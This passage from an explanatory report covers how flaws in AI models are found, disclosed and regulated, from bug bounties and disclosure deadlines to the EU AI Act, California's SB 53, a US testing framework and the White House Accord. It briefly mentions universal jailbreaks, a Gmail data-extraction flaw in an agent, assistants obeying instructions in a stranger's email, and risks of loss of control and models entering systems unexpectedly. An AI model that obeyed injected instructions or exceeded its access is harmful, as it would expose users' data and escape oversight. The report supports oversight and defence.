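A company can also withdraw the whole product, which stops further harm while it looks for a fix. Companies rarely do this for long unless a government makes them. American export controls kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, citing, among other concerns, the leak of chat titles and payment details earlier that month. The service returned about four weeks later. Both models ran on servers their developers controlled. An order to withdraw an open-weight model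 could stop official downloads but would do little about copies people already have.

### Bug bounties and disclosure

Outsiders found most of the flaws in the table, and they are often the first to notice one after release. A bug bounty gives them a reason to tell the company and permission to attack its product, which may otherwise be illegal.

Anthropic writes that public bounties bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge. The record on Fable 5 roughly fits this, since UK AISI got closer to a universal jailbreak in a brief first round than participants in the much longer bug bounty did. A bounty pays for the flaws it names, so one for universal jailbreaks may not bring in reports of privacy failures, such as a model leaking emails from a user's inbox.

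Security firms also look for flaws even when no bounty is offered, partly for the publicity. Researchers at Radware found that attackers could have extracted Gmail data through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). OpenAI launched the tool in February 2025, and news of the patch came out that September. Users who had linked their accounts may have been exposed without knowing it.

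People who find a software flaw usually tell the company privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. The deadline pressures the company to fix the flaw, and the delay keeps the method from criminals while there is no patch. This works well enough for hosted models but badly for open-weight models, because a patch may never reach the people at risk, and publishing after 90 days then helps attackers as well as defenders. Researchers could report the general class of attack and leave out the working version, but that would make the result harder for others to check.

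Disclosure laws mostly apply when there has been harm. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that a tester finds and nobody uses wouldn't normally trigger either rule, so the company can choose whether to tell the public about it.

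### Who can require a test or a delay

Most of the decisions described so far were voluntary. Four sets of rules now bear on tests before release, and their powers differ a great deal:

| Rules | Status | Power over a release | Privacy and everyday robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines | Robustness where a jailbreak could add to a large-scale risk; other laws cover most privacy failures |
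| California's SB 53 | Took effect on January 1, 2026 | None; developers must publish their assessments | Catastrophic risks only |
| US testing framework | Complete since August 2026, but still unpublished in September | None; taking part is voluntary | Tests hacking ability |
| White House Accord | Signed on September 29, 2026; first deadlines on December 31 | None; the pledges are voluntary | Names cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that enter systems unexpectedly |

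Only the EU has real power to stop a release. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. But developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch, so it has to notice a problem and step in.

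Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also make their safeguards robust against jailbreaks, so the code covers a universal jailbreak for biology. Large-scale harm to fundamental rights can also count as a systemic risk, which might include an enormous leak of personal data. An assistant that forwards one person's inbox to a stranger almost certainly doesn't qualify. That person would have to rely on the GDPR, which regulators mostly enforce after something has gone wrong.

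The Commission has begun to use its powers over general-purpose AI models, but cautiously. In June the European Parliament adopted changes to the AI Act, which Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers mostly a way for Brussels to buy time. The powers still took effect on schedule. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at that point, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

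SB 53 works through publicity. Large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new advanced model, they must also release a report summarising their assessments and describing how far outside evaluators took part. The state can seek fines but can't delay a launch. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, so a software bug that showed a million people's conversations to strangers wouldn't count. The rules may move to the federal level. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a national framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026).

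The federal testing framework comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

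Thirty days would be longer than SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the tests described in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) measure whether a model can hack, not whether an outsider can hijack the model or get at its users' data. CAISI's separate agreements with developers are also voluntary and concentrate on national security risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

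The government has kept the framework secret. Agencies met their August 1 deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would begin to use them, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials previewed it to Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished later that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There may be good reasons to classify the cyber tests themselves, but if the threshold and the procedure are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether a model that went on sale had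 passed, failed or skipped the tests.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general) is broader. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that both the internal team and the committee are supposed to make sure problems get fixed. On paper, this directly addresses the risk that executives dismiss warnings.

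In early December the companies added deadlines. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. But auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The commitment on boards is even less firm, since each company only "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

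Anthropic and OpenAI already have embedded evaluators, so the other four companies may have more to do to meet the deadline for auditors. A signatory could meet every date without checking whether its model outputs phone numbers or whether its assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email, since the accord doesn't mention either problem. It also doesn't specify what happens if an auditor finds a serious flaw the week before a launch. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it "a start", and the text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.
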